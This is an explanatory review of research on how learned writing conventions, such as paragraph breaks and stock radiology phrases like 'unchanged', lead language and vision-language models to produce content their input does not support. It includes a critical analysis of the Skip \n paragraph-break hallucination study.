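# How learned discourse conventions steer language models away from grounded content

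## What does it mean for a writing convention to override the input?

A language model that writes radiology reports receives a single chest X-ray, with no earlier scan for comparison. Its report says that "cardiac size is unchanged".

Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, use that sentence to illustrate a long-standing fault of automatic report writers. One image cannot show that a heart has stayed the same size, and the wording leaves out whether the heart is too large, which the doctor needs to know. The model probably learned the phrase from the reports it was trained on. Radiologists often compare a new scan with the last one, and Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, found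 the word "unchanged" in 28.5% of the reports in MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays. The wider question is whether language models learn such habits so strongly that they write the customary words even when the input does not support them.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation. A vision-language model also takes images as input. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that an image can enter the context as visual tokens, which influence the probabilities of the words that follow.

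Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the model to give high probability to the tokens that come next in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller set of examples, such as X-rays paired with their reports. In both stages, the standard training score measures how well the model matches the human text, not whether the input justified each word. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) makes this point about news summarisation. The journalists who wrote the example summaries often included true information that the article did not contain, so a system trained on these pairs can learn to add information that is missing from the article. The same problem occurs with radiology reports, where a radiologist may write "unchanged" after comparing the X-ray with an earlier scan that is not included in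 the model's training example.

### Faithful to the input, true of the world

The input is the material the model has to report on, such as a document, image, recording or table. Output is grounded, or faithful, if the input supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. Grounded output is often factual, but it can repeat an error in the input, and a factual statement can lack support in the input.

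In a medical example from *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025), a table records a 45-year-old man with a persistent cough, a diagnosis of pneumonia and the treatment "antibiotics". A model that turns the table into a sentence writes that the patient received amoxicillin. Doctors commonly prescribe amoxicillin for pneumonia, so the sentence may well be true, but the table doesn't specify which antibiotic he received. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the input states that Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the input.

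Researchers use the word "hallucination" for several of these things. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) uses it for any error a language model makes, while *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats it as the opposite of faithfulness. More useful here is the narrower sense, in which a hallucination is output that the input does not support, whether or not it is true. Maynez and colleagues define it this way. One of their systems summarised an article about the London mayoral election and added the year, 2016. The year was correct, but it counts as a hallucination because the article never mentioned it.

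This standard is stricter than that of Maynez and colleagues, who accept additions that are true and improve the summary. But an addition can be true without coming from the input. If a report calls a patient's heart unchanged when there was no earlier scan to compare, the statement may be true, but only by luck. In their study, annotators checked summaries of 500 BBC articles and found that over 90% of the added material was wrong. The systems dated from 2020 or earlier, so the figure is no guide to current models.

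### Boundaries, expected statements and closings

A discourse convention is a habitual way of organising or wording a kind of text. A genre is a recognisable kind of text with its own expected parts and phrases, such as a letter, a news report or a radiology report. Genre conventions often appear once, in a fixed place, like the greeting at the top of a letter. Other features, such as "I" and "you" in conversation, recur throughout a text because they serve its purpose.

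Readers expect a paragraph break to introduce a new subject, or at least a new aspect of the old one, but the convention doesn't specify what the new material should be. If a model has already described everything in a photograph and then starts another paragraph, the new material has to come from outside the photograph.

Other conventions concern the statements that readers expect from a genre, such as a comparison in a radiology report or a limitation in a research paper. These conventions fix the type of claim but not its details, so a single phrase can contain both grounded and ungrounded content. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) records the model MedGemma-4B writing "Stable cardiomegaly" with no access to earlier studies. One X-ray can show cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, but calling it "stable" requires comparison with an earlier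 study.

Convention almost determines the exact wording of closings, such as the regards at the end of a letter or the thanks to viewers at the end of a video.

These differences affect what a researcher can test. When the transcript of a silent recording contains a stock farewell, the wording alone is almost enough to identify where it came from. A change of subject after a paragraph break has no such distinctive wording, so the researcher has to compare the amount of unsupported content with and without the break. Expected statements, such as comparisons and limitations, are even harder to test in one respect, because they are often appropriate and the researcher has to check each one against the input.

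Many learned associations are not discourse conventions. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) found that captioning models tended to invent a dining table after words such as "sitting" and "top", and a sink after "kitchen". These associations reflect which things appear together in the world, or at least in captions, not how a text is organised. Models learn both object associations and discourse conventions from the statistics of their training text, so evidence of one makes the other more plausible but does not prove it. Much of the research on vision-language models concerns object associations, so it is only indirect evidence about discourse conventions.

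### Separating the prior from the input

A short equation makes the idea of a pull against the input more exact. Let y be a candidate for the next token, t the text so far (including any instruction), and x the input. Then

log p(y | x, t) = log p(y | t) + PMI(y; x | t)

On the left is the logarithm of the probability that y comes next, given both the input and the text so far. The term p(y | t) is the prior: the probability of y from the wording alone, without the input. PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, the amount by which the input changes the log-probability of y:

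PMI(y; x | t) = log p(y | x, t) − log p(y | t)

It is positive if the input makes the token more likely, negative if the input makes it less likely, and zero if the input makes no difference. *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister, 2022) applies these quantities to news summaries. The equation is true by definition, as substituting the second line into the first shows. It gives a way to divide the credit for a word between the two terms, but it does not describe how a model works inside, and a model need not compute the terms separately.

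Here is an invented example. A vision-language model is describing a photograph of a beach and has reached the point of naming an object.

| Next word | Probability without the image | Probability with the image | PMI (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| surfboard | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.39 |
| umbrella | 0.02 | 0.04 | +0.69 |

The image divides the probability of "surfboard" by four and doubles that of "umbrella", shifting the odds eightfold towards "umbrella". But "surfboard" was ten times as likely based on the wording alone, so it remains ahead, at 0.05 to 0.04. If no other word is more likely and the software always picks the most likely token, the description will contain a surfboard.

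*BTS* (Shin, 2026) found this behavior in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an openly available vision-language model. In its captions for 500 photographs, 18.5% of all generated tokens were content words that ranked first even though the image had lowered their probability. Such a word isn't necessarily wrong, since the image can lower a probability that was too high and still leave the right word in first place. But pointwise mutual information (PMI) can help identify wrong answers. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in the picture, it ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one in 78 to 81% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

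Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, study the same conflict using sentences with a missing word. One reads "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and the picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. From the text alone, a model may guess "volleyball" when the correct word is "soccer". They measure the strength of the prior by dividing the text-only probability of the model's guess by the sum of that probability and the correct word's. (If the umbrella were correct in the earlier beach example, the surfboard would score 0.20/0.22, or about 0.91.) Across 2,839 items and five models, the models completed fewer sentences correctly when the prior was stronger.

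They also conclude that a prior can override evidence that the model has recognised. When Google's small model Gemma 3 4B received the image but kept the wrong guess it had made from the text alone, it still correctly answered 92.9% of questions like "Is soccer being played in the image?" But the right answer to those questions was always yes. On questions where the right answer was no, such as whether the women were playing volleyball, the model scored 16.1%. A general leaning towards "yes" would produce much the same pattern, so the high score is weak evidence that the model had recognised anything.

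"Override" therefore covers two situations. In the beach example, the input counts against the word, but the prior outweighs it. In the X-ray example, the input has no bearing on the claim, so PMI should be near zero and the prior largely determines the wording. Many of the conventions at issue seem to belong to the second situation. Van der Poel and colleagues found that, in annotated news summaries, the model was more uncertain about the next token where a hallucination began than at tokens the article supported. They suggest that a model falls back on frequent wording when it is unsure how to continue. The finding is a correlation, and the uncertainty could have other sources, but it is what one would expect if priors matter most where the input constrains the wording least.

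PMI measures how strongly a word depends on the image, so it can mislead about truth in both directions. *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (Favero, Zancato and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model needs no image to write a preposition or to finish "Peanut bu" correctly. Low dependence is harmless in those cases. High dependence doesn't guarantee that the image supports the claim. An X-ray that shows tubes and lines suggests a hospital patient who has had several scans, which could raise the probability of "unchanged" without showing that anything has stayed the same.

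Nobody can compute the true prior, because it is an average over all the inputs the model might have received. Shin approximates it by running the same model without the image, and warns that the result is only a stand-in. Van der Poel and colleagues instead train a separate language model. The approximation matters for correcting an override as well as measuring it, because some decoding methods, such as the one in *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023), subtract the estimated prior to give the input more influence.

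### What would show a convention at work

Subtracting a prior does not reveal where it came from. Showing that a discourse convention produced a piece of unsupported text requires evidence of three things: the convention appears in the training text, the output follows it where the input gives no support, and changing the convention or the cue that triggers it changes the output.

It is often hard to check whether a model's training data contains the pattern. Researchers can access fine-tuning sets such as MIMIC-CXR and count the words. But outsiders cannot inspect the pretraining text of most large commercial models, so they have to infer what it contains from what similar text usually looks like.

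Showing that the output lacks support requires comparing it with the input, either by hand or with an automatic measure. For image descriptions, Rohrbach and colleagues devised CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which measures either the share of captions that name at least one object absent from the image or the share of all mentioned objects that are absent. CHAIR matches words against a list of 80 kinds of object. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that this makes "people" count as an error in a caption that merely calls an empty park a great place for people to enjoy.

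The intervention does the most to rule out other explanations. A captioner that reports a surfboard that isn't there may be following its prior, or it may have mistaken a plank for one. Rohrbach and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes by training one model to predict words from earlier words alone and another to predict objects from the image alone. Among the five versions of a captioner they compared, those that invented more objects tended to make the mistakes that the text-only model would make. This is good reason to suspect the prior, but it is a correlation across five versions of one system, and they did not alter the training captions from which the captioner would have learned the habit.

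Few studies meet all three requirements. Retraining a model on altered text is expensive, so most experiments change only the cue, for instance by preventing a paragraph break. A change in the output shows that the cue matters, but not how the model came to respond to it. Studies of radiology reports that mention earlier scans missing from the input come closest to a full demonstration. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) removed sentences about earlier scans from the training reports, retrained the model and reduced the unsupported mentions by 99.8%.

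## What happens at the boundaries of human texts, and do language models learn it?

A model can learn to change the subject at paragraph breaks only if the writers of its training text do. Linguists and computer scientists looked for this pattern in real texts long before language models could write, and they found that writers follow a looser convention than the one schools teach.

### How texts hold together

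In "The museum closed early. A pipe had burst in the basement", a reader takes the second sentence as the reason for the first, although no word marks it as one. Discourse researchers call this link a coherence relation. If the second sentence were "Lisbon has many hills", the reader would look for a connection and probably give up. Jerry Hobbs proposed a set of coherence relations in 1979, and William Mann and Sandra Thompson developed a system called Rhetorical Structure Theory in the 1980s.

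*Surprise! Uniform Information Density Isn't the Whole Story* (Tsipidi, Nowak and colleagues, 2024) describes how the theory represents a text as a tree. The leaves are short fragments, usually clauses. Relations such as "consequence" or "elaboration" join neighbouring fragments into larger spans, which join in turn until one tree covers the whole text. A part with essential information is a nucleus, and a supporting part is a satellite. In the museum example, the closure is the nucleus and the burst pipe is the satellite. A new paragraph has to join the tree somewhere, so even a sharp change of subject keeps some relation to the earlier text, if only because both passages develop the same theme.

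Grosz and Sidner (1986), in *Attention, Intentions, and the Structure of Discourse*, doubt that any fixed list of relations is enough, because people speak and write for an open-ended variety of purposes. In their theory, a discourse consists of segments, each with a purpose that usually serves a larger one. They model the participants' attention as a stack. Opening a segment adds an item to the top, and closing the segment removes that item and uncovers the one below.

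The stack helps to explain digressions. Two people are discussing Bill's work at a company called ABC when one remarks, "Speaking of Bill, that reminds me, he came to dinner last week." Bill stays in focus, but the dinner does not serve the purpose of the earlier conversation, which remains on the stack beneath the digression. A phrase such as "anyway" or "getting back to ABC" closes the digression. The stack also affects what pronouns refer to. In another of their examples, a speaker mentions that John left the groceries, breaks off to tell some children to stop what they are doing, and continues, "and I put them away after he left." Listeners take "them" to mean the groceries rather than the children, because the segment about the children has closed.

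Grosz and Sidner list the paragraph break among the signs that a segment is complete, along with "fine", "OK" and "The End". If they are right, a break shows that something has finished but not what comes next. The writer may return to an earlier subject, open a new one, or stop if the text has served its purpose. The theory rests on close analysis of a few examples, such as an old essay on the dangers of the movies, so it explains what a break can do but not how often writers use it that way.

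### Finding topic changes by counting words

*TextTiling* (Hearst, 1997) offers a way to measure what happens at the boundaries between subtopics. It describes a program that divides explanatory articles into passages on different subtopics. The program assumes that each passage keeps reusing a set of words, and that many of those words change when the subtopic does.

The program discards very common words, reduces the others to their roots and cuts the text into strips of 20 words. (The common words still count towards the length of a strip.) At each gap between strips, it compares the block of ten strips before the gap with the block of ten after it:

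similarity = Σ a(t) b(t) / √(Σ a(t)² × Σ b(t)²)

Here a(t) and b(t) are the number of times the word t occurs in the first and second blocks, and the sums run over all the words that remain. The result is 0 if the blocks share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. If one block contains "moon" twice and "orbit" once, and the other contains "moon" once and "star" twice, the top of the fraction is 2 × 1 = 2, the bottom is √(5 × 5) = 5, and the similarity is 0.4. The program then slides both blocks along by one strip and repeats the calculation.

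It also smooths the scores slightly to remove small dips. A low score is not enough to mark a boundary, because some writers vary their vocabulary all the time. The program therefore looks for valleys. From each gap it climbs to the nearest peak in similarity on either side and adds the two differences in height:

depth = (left peak − similarity at the gap) + (right peak − similarity at the gap)

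Here is an invented example with five gaps, after any smoothing.

| Gap | Similarity | Drop from left peak | Drop from right peak | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third gap is the likely topic boundary because it is almost ten times as deep as any other. To decide how many boundaries to keep, Hearst sets each document's cutoff at the average depth minus one standard deviation, or minus half a standard deviation to be stricter. This suits an article with many gaps. With only five, the looser cutoff falls below zero and excludes nothing, so it is better to rank the gaps by depth. Finally, the program moves each boundary to a nearby paragraph break.

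Hearst tested the method on 12 magazine articles, most of them 1,800 to 2,500 words long. Seven readers per article marked the paragraph breaks where the topic changed, and Hearst counted a break as a true boundary if at least three readers marked it. With the stricter cutoff, the program found 59% of the true boundaries, and 71% of the boundaries it chose were true. The readers averaged 71% and 83% on the same two measures.

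On average, the readers marked a change of topic at only 39.1% of the paragraph breaks. Hearst points out that writers sometimes start a paragraph just to make the page easier to read, as in newspapers with narrow columns, and that the role of the break varies with genre and language.

This experiment cannot show how much more often topics change at a paragraph break than in the middle of a paragraph, because readers could mark only paragraph breaks and TextTiling moves its own boundaries to them. But Hearst describes an earlier analysis by Youmans, who counted how many words appeared for the first time in each stretch of 35 words. The count sometimes changed direction at the start of a paragraph, but often did so a sentence or two later.

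In one of the articles, the 19th paragraph answers a question from the end of the 18th, so the discussion continues across the break. But the 19th paragraph opens with "For the last two centuries, astronomers have studied", a phrase typical of a fresh start, and five of the seven readers marked a change of topic there. TextTiling, which looks only at repeated words, found no significant dip. The opening phrase probably misled the readers, although Hearst did not test a version without it.

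### Surprisal

Topic changes are one kind of turn in a text. A more general way to look for turns is to measure how hard each word is to predict from the words before it. Surprisal does this:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ p(word | everything before it)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Entropy is the expected surprisal of the next word. It is high when many continuations are about equally likely and zero when only one is possible.

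Genzel and Charniak (2002), in *Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, started from a principle of information theory: the most efficient way to send a message through a noisy channel is at a constant rate. If writers are efficient in this sense, the average word should be about as hard to predict late in an article as early on, provided that the reader remembers the earlier sentences. The models of the time could not make good use of distant context, so Genzel and Charniak tested a consequence of the idea. In simplified notation:

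H(word | earlier sentences, this sentence) = H(word | this sentence) − I(word; earlier sentences | this sentence)

H is entropy, and "this sentence" means the part of the sentence before the word. I is mutual information, the average of the pointwise mutual information introduced earlier, and measures how much the earlier sentences help to predict the word. The amount of earlier text increases as an article goes on, so the mutual information should grow. If the left side stays constant, the first term on the right must grow as well. Sentences taken out of context should therefore get harder to predict towards the end of an article.

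In *Wall Street Journal* articles, determiners and prepositions became harder to predict, as did nouns and verbs. The choice of nouns and verbs depends on the subject, but writers draw on the same small set of determiners and prepositions throughout.

In one of Genzel and Charniak's three measurements, the second sentence of an article was much easier to predict than the trend implied. They point out that 1.5% of second sentences in the collection began with "the terms were not disclosed". Business reporters used this stock statement in the same place often enough to help lower the average difficulty of predicting second sentences across a year of news.

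The rise also seems to occur within paragraphs, on a smaller scale. According to Keller (2004), in *The Entropy Rate Principle as a Predictor of Processing Effort*, Genzel and Charniak found it there in a follow-up study, and found it in Russian and Spanish as well as English. The first sentence of a paragraph is thus easier to predict without context than a later one. This would make sense if a paragraph break partly resets the subject, so that the first sentence depends less on what came before.

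But the effect of sentence position on entropy is small. Keller repeated the original experiment and found that position correlated at up to 0.65 with the average entropy of all sentences at that position. For individual sentences, the correlation never exceeded 0.083, so position accounted for less than 1% of the variation in entropy. Part of the effect came from sentence length, because longer sentences tend to come earlier in an article, but a weak relationship remained after Keller controlled for length. These figures are for a sentence's position in the whole article, not in its paragraph.

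*Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (Verma, Tomlin and Klein, 2023), however, found no clear evidence that the rate is constant. The study measured it directly with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that can take earlier text into account. In two collections of English news and one of Arabic news, average surprisal fell sharply over the opening words of an article. After that, the pattern differed between collections, with surprisal declining in one and rising before it levelled off in another. The rise for isolated sentences is real, but it alone does not show how much the earlier text contributes at any point, including a paragraph break.

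A more direct approach is to compare the words on either side of a boundary. *Surprise!* cites work by Qian and Jaeger (2011) that relates changes in surprisal to topic shifts in text. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) compares the average surprisal of the last one, two or three words of a paragraph with that of the same number of words at the start of the next. It treats a spike at the boundary as a departure from an even flow of information.

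Tsipidi and colleagues asked whether the structure of a whole text helps to predict where surprisal rises and falls. They used language models to calculate the surprisal of each token in English and Spanish texts. They then used a statistical model to predict these values from the length of the current token and the surprisal of the previous one. In further versions of this model, they added information about structure, such as how far the token was from the nearest boundary, or how many spans of the tree opened or closed at that point.

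The added information improved the predictions, and a tree built with Rhetorical Structure Theory helped more than the division into paragraphs and sentences. Paragraph breaks therefore mark a text's structure only roughly, since much of that structure lies in relations between clauses, which typography does not show.

### What models have learned about breaks

The surprisal values in these newer studies come from language models, so they reflect the models as well as the texts, but they are hard to interpret as evidence of learning. If surprisal jumps at a boundary, the model may have learned that many subjects can follow, or it may have failed to predict a change of subject that a human reader would have expected.

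The effect of further training is easier to interpret. When Verma and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on news articles, surprisal fell, especially at the beginning of an article. They suggest that a fine-tuned model has learned the vocabulary and conventions of its genre, while the original model has to infer the genre from the first few words. They did not separate the effects of vocabulary and conventions, so the improvement may come more from familiar names than from learning how news stories open. Giving the model the headline also made the opening words much easier to predict, but it made little difference after 100 words.

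Bai, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Semantics of the Unwritten*, tested the effect of paragraph breaks. They fine-tuned two models to continue a text from its beginning or from a prompt. One was a Chinese GPT-2 whose pretraining text had no markers for the end of a paragraph or document. They fine-tuned versions of it on 1,615 school essays. All the versions compared here were trained with a marker at the end of each essay, and some also with one at the end of every paragraph.

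| Training essays | Continuations that reached an ending | Perplexity of the end marker |
|---|---|---|
| No paragraph markers | 76.4% | 22.15 |
| Marker between paragraphs | 90.3% | 8.92 |
| Marker at the end of every paragraph | 93.1% | 2.74 |

Perplexity is roughly one divided by the probability the model gave the correct token, so lower is better. The model became much better at recognising the end of an essay once it had learned where paragraphs end. Four native speakers compared the endings of 50 essays. In 66% of the comparisons that weren't ties, they preferred the version with end-of-paragraph markers to the one without. This fits Grosz and Sidner's account, in which a writer can decide at the end of a segment whether there is more to say.

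The second model was the smallest English GPT-2, which had already seen line breaks in pretraining. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 199,000 stories. When line breaks appeared only between paragraphs and the end marker directly followed the last word, the marker had a perplexity of 4.32. When they also put a line break between the last paragraph and the end marker, the marker's perplexity was 20,535. It had been 26,479 before fine-tuning, so the training barely helped. Using a new end-of-paragraph marker in the same position lowered the perplexity to 2.26.

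Bai and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 tends not to end a text after a line break, even when the training stories end that way. Presumably the model had learned in pretraining that more text follows a line break. If this carries over to other models, it could matter a great deal for grounded writing, because a model that had written a line break would be likely to continue whether or not the input contained anything more to write about.

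However, such a large number calls for caution. The stories averaged 12 paragraphs, so about one line break in 12 led to an ending, and a model that had learned only this frequency would have had a perplexity of around 12. The reported figure is more than a thousand times higher, which suggests that the training set-up may have contributed. The perplexities are also averaged over separate texts, so a few extreme cases can inflate them. And GPT-2 is far older and smaller than today's chat models, which developers train to finish their answers.

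Bai and colleagues also read some of the texts that the models produced. Without paragraph markers, a continuation began close to the prompt and then got worse. With end-of-paragraph markers, the model wrote several paragraphs that related to the prompt and reached a reasonable ending, but each paragraph was more independent of the others than in human writing. The model seems to have learned that a new paragraph introduces new material, but less well how that material should connect with what came before. This impression comes from a handful of examples, and the study did not measure how independent the paragraphs were.

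The text a model writes after a paragraph break doesn't show how much of it was already determined at the break. *ParaScopes* (2025) tests the hypothesis that a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token, already contain information about the next paragraph at the newline token between two paragraphs. The experiment uses up to a million texts generated by the model under study, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Another language model scores each attempt to decode the next paragraph from these activations, judging whether the decoded text has the right subject and whether it preserves the names and details of the real paragraph.

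If a decoder recovered only the paragraph's subject, the model might have set only the topic at the break, with the details determined later. If the decoder also recovered names and details, much of the paragraph's content would already have been present before its first word. Either way, the decoder would not show where the content came from. The texts in this experiment answer general questions rather than report on a document or an image, so there is no input for a paragraph to contradict.

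The same limit applies to all the evidence on breaks in this section. Subjects often change at paragraph breaks, so a model that expects a change has learned something true about text. When a magazine writer moves from the chemistry of the moon to how the moon got its shape, the new subject comes from what the writer knows. A model's expectation of a change becomes a fault only if the model invents the new subject. Researchers have tested for this with image descriptions.

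## Does a paragraph break make a model describe things that are not there?

Han, Bai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Skip \N* that a paragraph break does make a model describe things that are not there. (The "\n" is code for a new line, and two in a row make a paragraph break.) They reason that if the text after a break in the training data usually differs in meaning from the text before it, a model will learn to write something different after a break. The model's opening sentences about a photograph are mostly accurate, so they expect a next paragraph that differs from them to be less accurate. They call this tendency "semantic shift bias".

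The claim that text after a paragraph break is less accurate, and not just different, needs more support than they give it. A second paragraph can move from a surfer to the beach behind him and still be accurate. But a few sentences can cover most of what a photograph shows, so the model may soon have to take its new subjects from what descriptions of similar photographs usually mention.

To test the idea, Han and colleagues asked six openly available vision-language models for detailed descriptions of 5,000 photographs from MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. They used CHAIR to score the descriptions for invented objects. They also compared greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, with sampling, which draws one at random according to the probabilities. The figures below are for greedy decoding unless stated otherwise.

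The equation for CHAIR in *Skip \N* appears to swap its two labels. It defines C_s as the share of mentioned objects that are false and C_i as the share of captions with a false object. Other work, such as *HallE-Control* (2023), uses "i" for objects and "s" for sentences or captions. The C_s figures in *Skip \N* are also always higher than the C_i figures, as one would expect if C_s measures captions, because a caption that names ten objects counts as wrong if just one is false. C_s below therefore refers to the share of captions with a false object.

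### Errors before and after a break

The first test divides the captions at the break and scores the two parts separately.

| Model | Captions with a false object, before the break | After | Objects that are false, before the break | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 18.14% | 53.42% | 6.09% | 23.33% |
| Fuyu-8B | 17.36% | 58.22% | 6.84% | 29.23% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 48.12% | 55.88% | 14.47% | 29.45% |
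| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.24% | 57.23% | 7.37% | 28.06% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 20.12% | 52.11% | 6.60% | 23.77% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 24.26% | 58.83% | 8.91% | 31.49% |

Objects mentioned after a paragraph break are more likely to be hallucinated than those mentioned before it, nearly four times as likely for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The share of captions with hallucinations also rises after the break, but that could be because the second part is longer and has more chances to go wrong.

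The break may not be the cause, because text after a break also comes later in the answer, and models make more mistakes late in long answers, as *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) confirms. *ONLY* (2025) reports that raising LLaVA-1.5's limit from 64 to 128 tokens increased the share of its captions with a false object from 26.2% to 55.0%.

InstructBLIP's share rose almost as much, from 31.2% to 57.0%, though the model probably writes few paragraph breaks. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, 48.44% of its complete captions contained a false object, compared with 48.12% for the text before a break, so hardly any captions had their first false object only after a break. If InstructBLIP behaved similarly in the other study, length alone can produce a rise of the size shown in the table.

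The table's "before" and "after" error rates may also cover different sets of captions. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the error rate after a break (57.23%) is higher than the rate for complete captions (51.74%). A false object after the break also makes the complete caption wrong, so the "after" rate can be higher only if it leaves out captions that had no break. The "before" rate may include them. If LLaVA writes a second paragraph mainly for crowded or confusing photographs, those photographs could account for part of the difference between the "before" and "after" rates.

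### Putting a break where the model did not

The second test is better because the researchers chose where the break went. They let the model finish its first, second or third sentence, inserted a paragraph break and let it continue. This table gives, for three of the models, the share of complete captions with a false object.

| Model | No inserted break | Break after first sentence | After second | After third |
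|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 48.56% | 47.42% | 49.36% | 54.54% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 48.44% | 58.28% | 59.52% | 58.18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.74% | 55.28% | 56.42% | 60.58% |

With 5,000 captions in each group, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 2 percentage points. BakLLaVA's small fall after the first sentence is within that range, but its rise after the third sentence and all the increases for the other two models are larger.

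InstructBLIP seldom starts a new paragraph by itself, yet inserting a break raised its error rate by about 10 points, a larger increase than in either of the other models. Whatever makes a break harmful seems to be present even in a model that rarely writes one.

But an inserted break may also make the caption longer. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-2 tended to keep writing after a line break. If these models do the same, a break after the third sentence could prolong a caption that was about to end, giving the model more chances to name a false object. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are consistent with this. A break after the third sentence raised the share of captions with an error by almost 9 points, but the share of named objects that were false rose only from 15.35% to 16.95%. For InstructBLIP, a break after the second sentence raised the share of false objects more, from 14.53% to 18.63%.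 Longer captions could explain some of that increase too, since objects named later in a caption are more often false.

For LLaVA and BakLLaVA, the latest break did the most harm. If a break made everything after it less reliable, the earliest one should have done the most, because the most text follows it. The result could mean that a change of subject becomes risky only once the model has described the main things in the picture, or that a late break mainly prevents the caption from ending. Han and colleagues could have helped decide between these explanations by reporting the lengths of the captions or by inserting something else, such as "Also", for comparison, but they did neither.

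### Preventing the break

The third test removes breaks. Before a model chooses a token, it gives every possible token a score called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(L_i) / Σ exp(L_j)

Here L_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over all tokens. Han and colleagues set the logit of the newline token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. The probability of every other token is then divided by 1 − p(newline), so the probabilities still add up to 1.

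Preventing paragraph breaks can have the side effect of shortening captions, and shorter captions contain fewer errors. Suppose a model has finished a sentence and gives a probability of 0.5 to a newline, 0.3 to the marker that ends the caption and 0.2 to the word "The". With greedy decoding, it would start a new paragraph. If the newline is blocked, the end marker has a probability of 0.6 and "The" has 0.4, so the caption ends.

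To correct for this, Han and colleagues cut the end off the ordinary captions to match the length of the captions without breaks. The table shows the share of captions that mention an object not in the image.

| Model | Ordinary captions, full length | Ordinary captions, cut to equal length | Captions without breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 48.56% | 44.00% | 38.96% |
| Fuyu-8B | 59.74% | 44.36% | 38.14% |
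| InstructBLIP-7B | 48.44% | 48.38% | 48.30% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.74% | 45.04% | 38.62% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 62.62% | 35.04% | 33.02% |

When captions are compared at equal length, suppressing the newline lowers MiniGPT-v2's error rate by only 2 points. Without this correction, the rate falls by almost half, but nearly all of that drop comes from shorter captions. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, about half of the 13-point improvement remains at equal length. LLaVA-1.5-13B's error rate falls from 42.10% to 35.32% at equal length, so nearly doubling the size of the model did not weaken the effect.

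InstructBLIP barely changed. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because InstructBLIP writes few paragraph breaks and so avoiding them could help only a little.

The effect also depends on how the software chooses tokens. With sampling, the improvement for LLaVA-1.5-7B at equal length shrank from 6.4 points to 1.7 points, and an improvement that small could be chance. BakLLaVA, Fuyu-8B, MiniGPT-v2 and LLaVA-1.5-13B still improved by about 3 to 5 points.

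Captions of equal length may still differ in content. A short, complete caption may end with a general remark about a lively scene, while the first part of a longer caption may still be listing objects. The remark names no object, so it cannot add an error, but it also cannot change the share of mentioned objects that are false. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, that share fell too, from 13.24% to 11.35%. This drop is the best evidence in the study that a break does some harm beyond making captions longer, though the harm is much smaller than the before-and-after figures suggest.

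### Asking for one paragraph

Users can't normally change a model's logits, so Han and colleagues also tried changing the instruction from "Please describe this image in detail" to "Please describe this image in detail in one paragraph."

The new instruction made LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions shorter but, for their length, less accurate. The share of captions containing a false object fell from 51.74% to 39.40%, so the instruction seemed to work almost as well for this model. But when the researchers cut its ordinary captions to the same length, only 36.16% contained a false object. The share of false objects was also higher with the instruction, at 12.54% compared with 10.98%.

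This result does not fit the hypothesis well. When Han and colleagues combined the new instruction with newline suppression, the error rate was 39.38%, almost the same as with the instruction alone. LLaVA had evidently stopped writing breaks, yet it made more mistakes than in an ordinary caption of equal length. Han and colleagues suggest that the changed wording may have harmed the descriptions. A model that must fit everything into one paragraph may also reach the doubtful background objects sooner, but they did not test this.

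The instruction did help some of the other models at equal length. LLaVA-1.5-13B fell from 42.42% to 37.64%, and MiniGPT-v2 from 54.90% to 49.28%. Fuyu-8B got slightly worse. Han and colleagues suggest this may be because its developers had not trained it to follow instructions.

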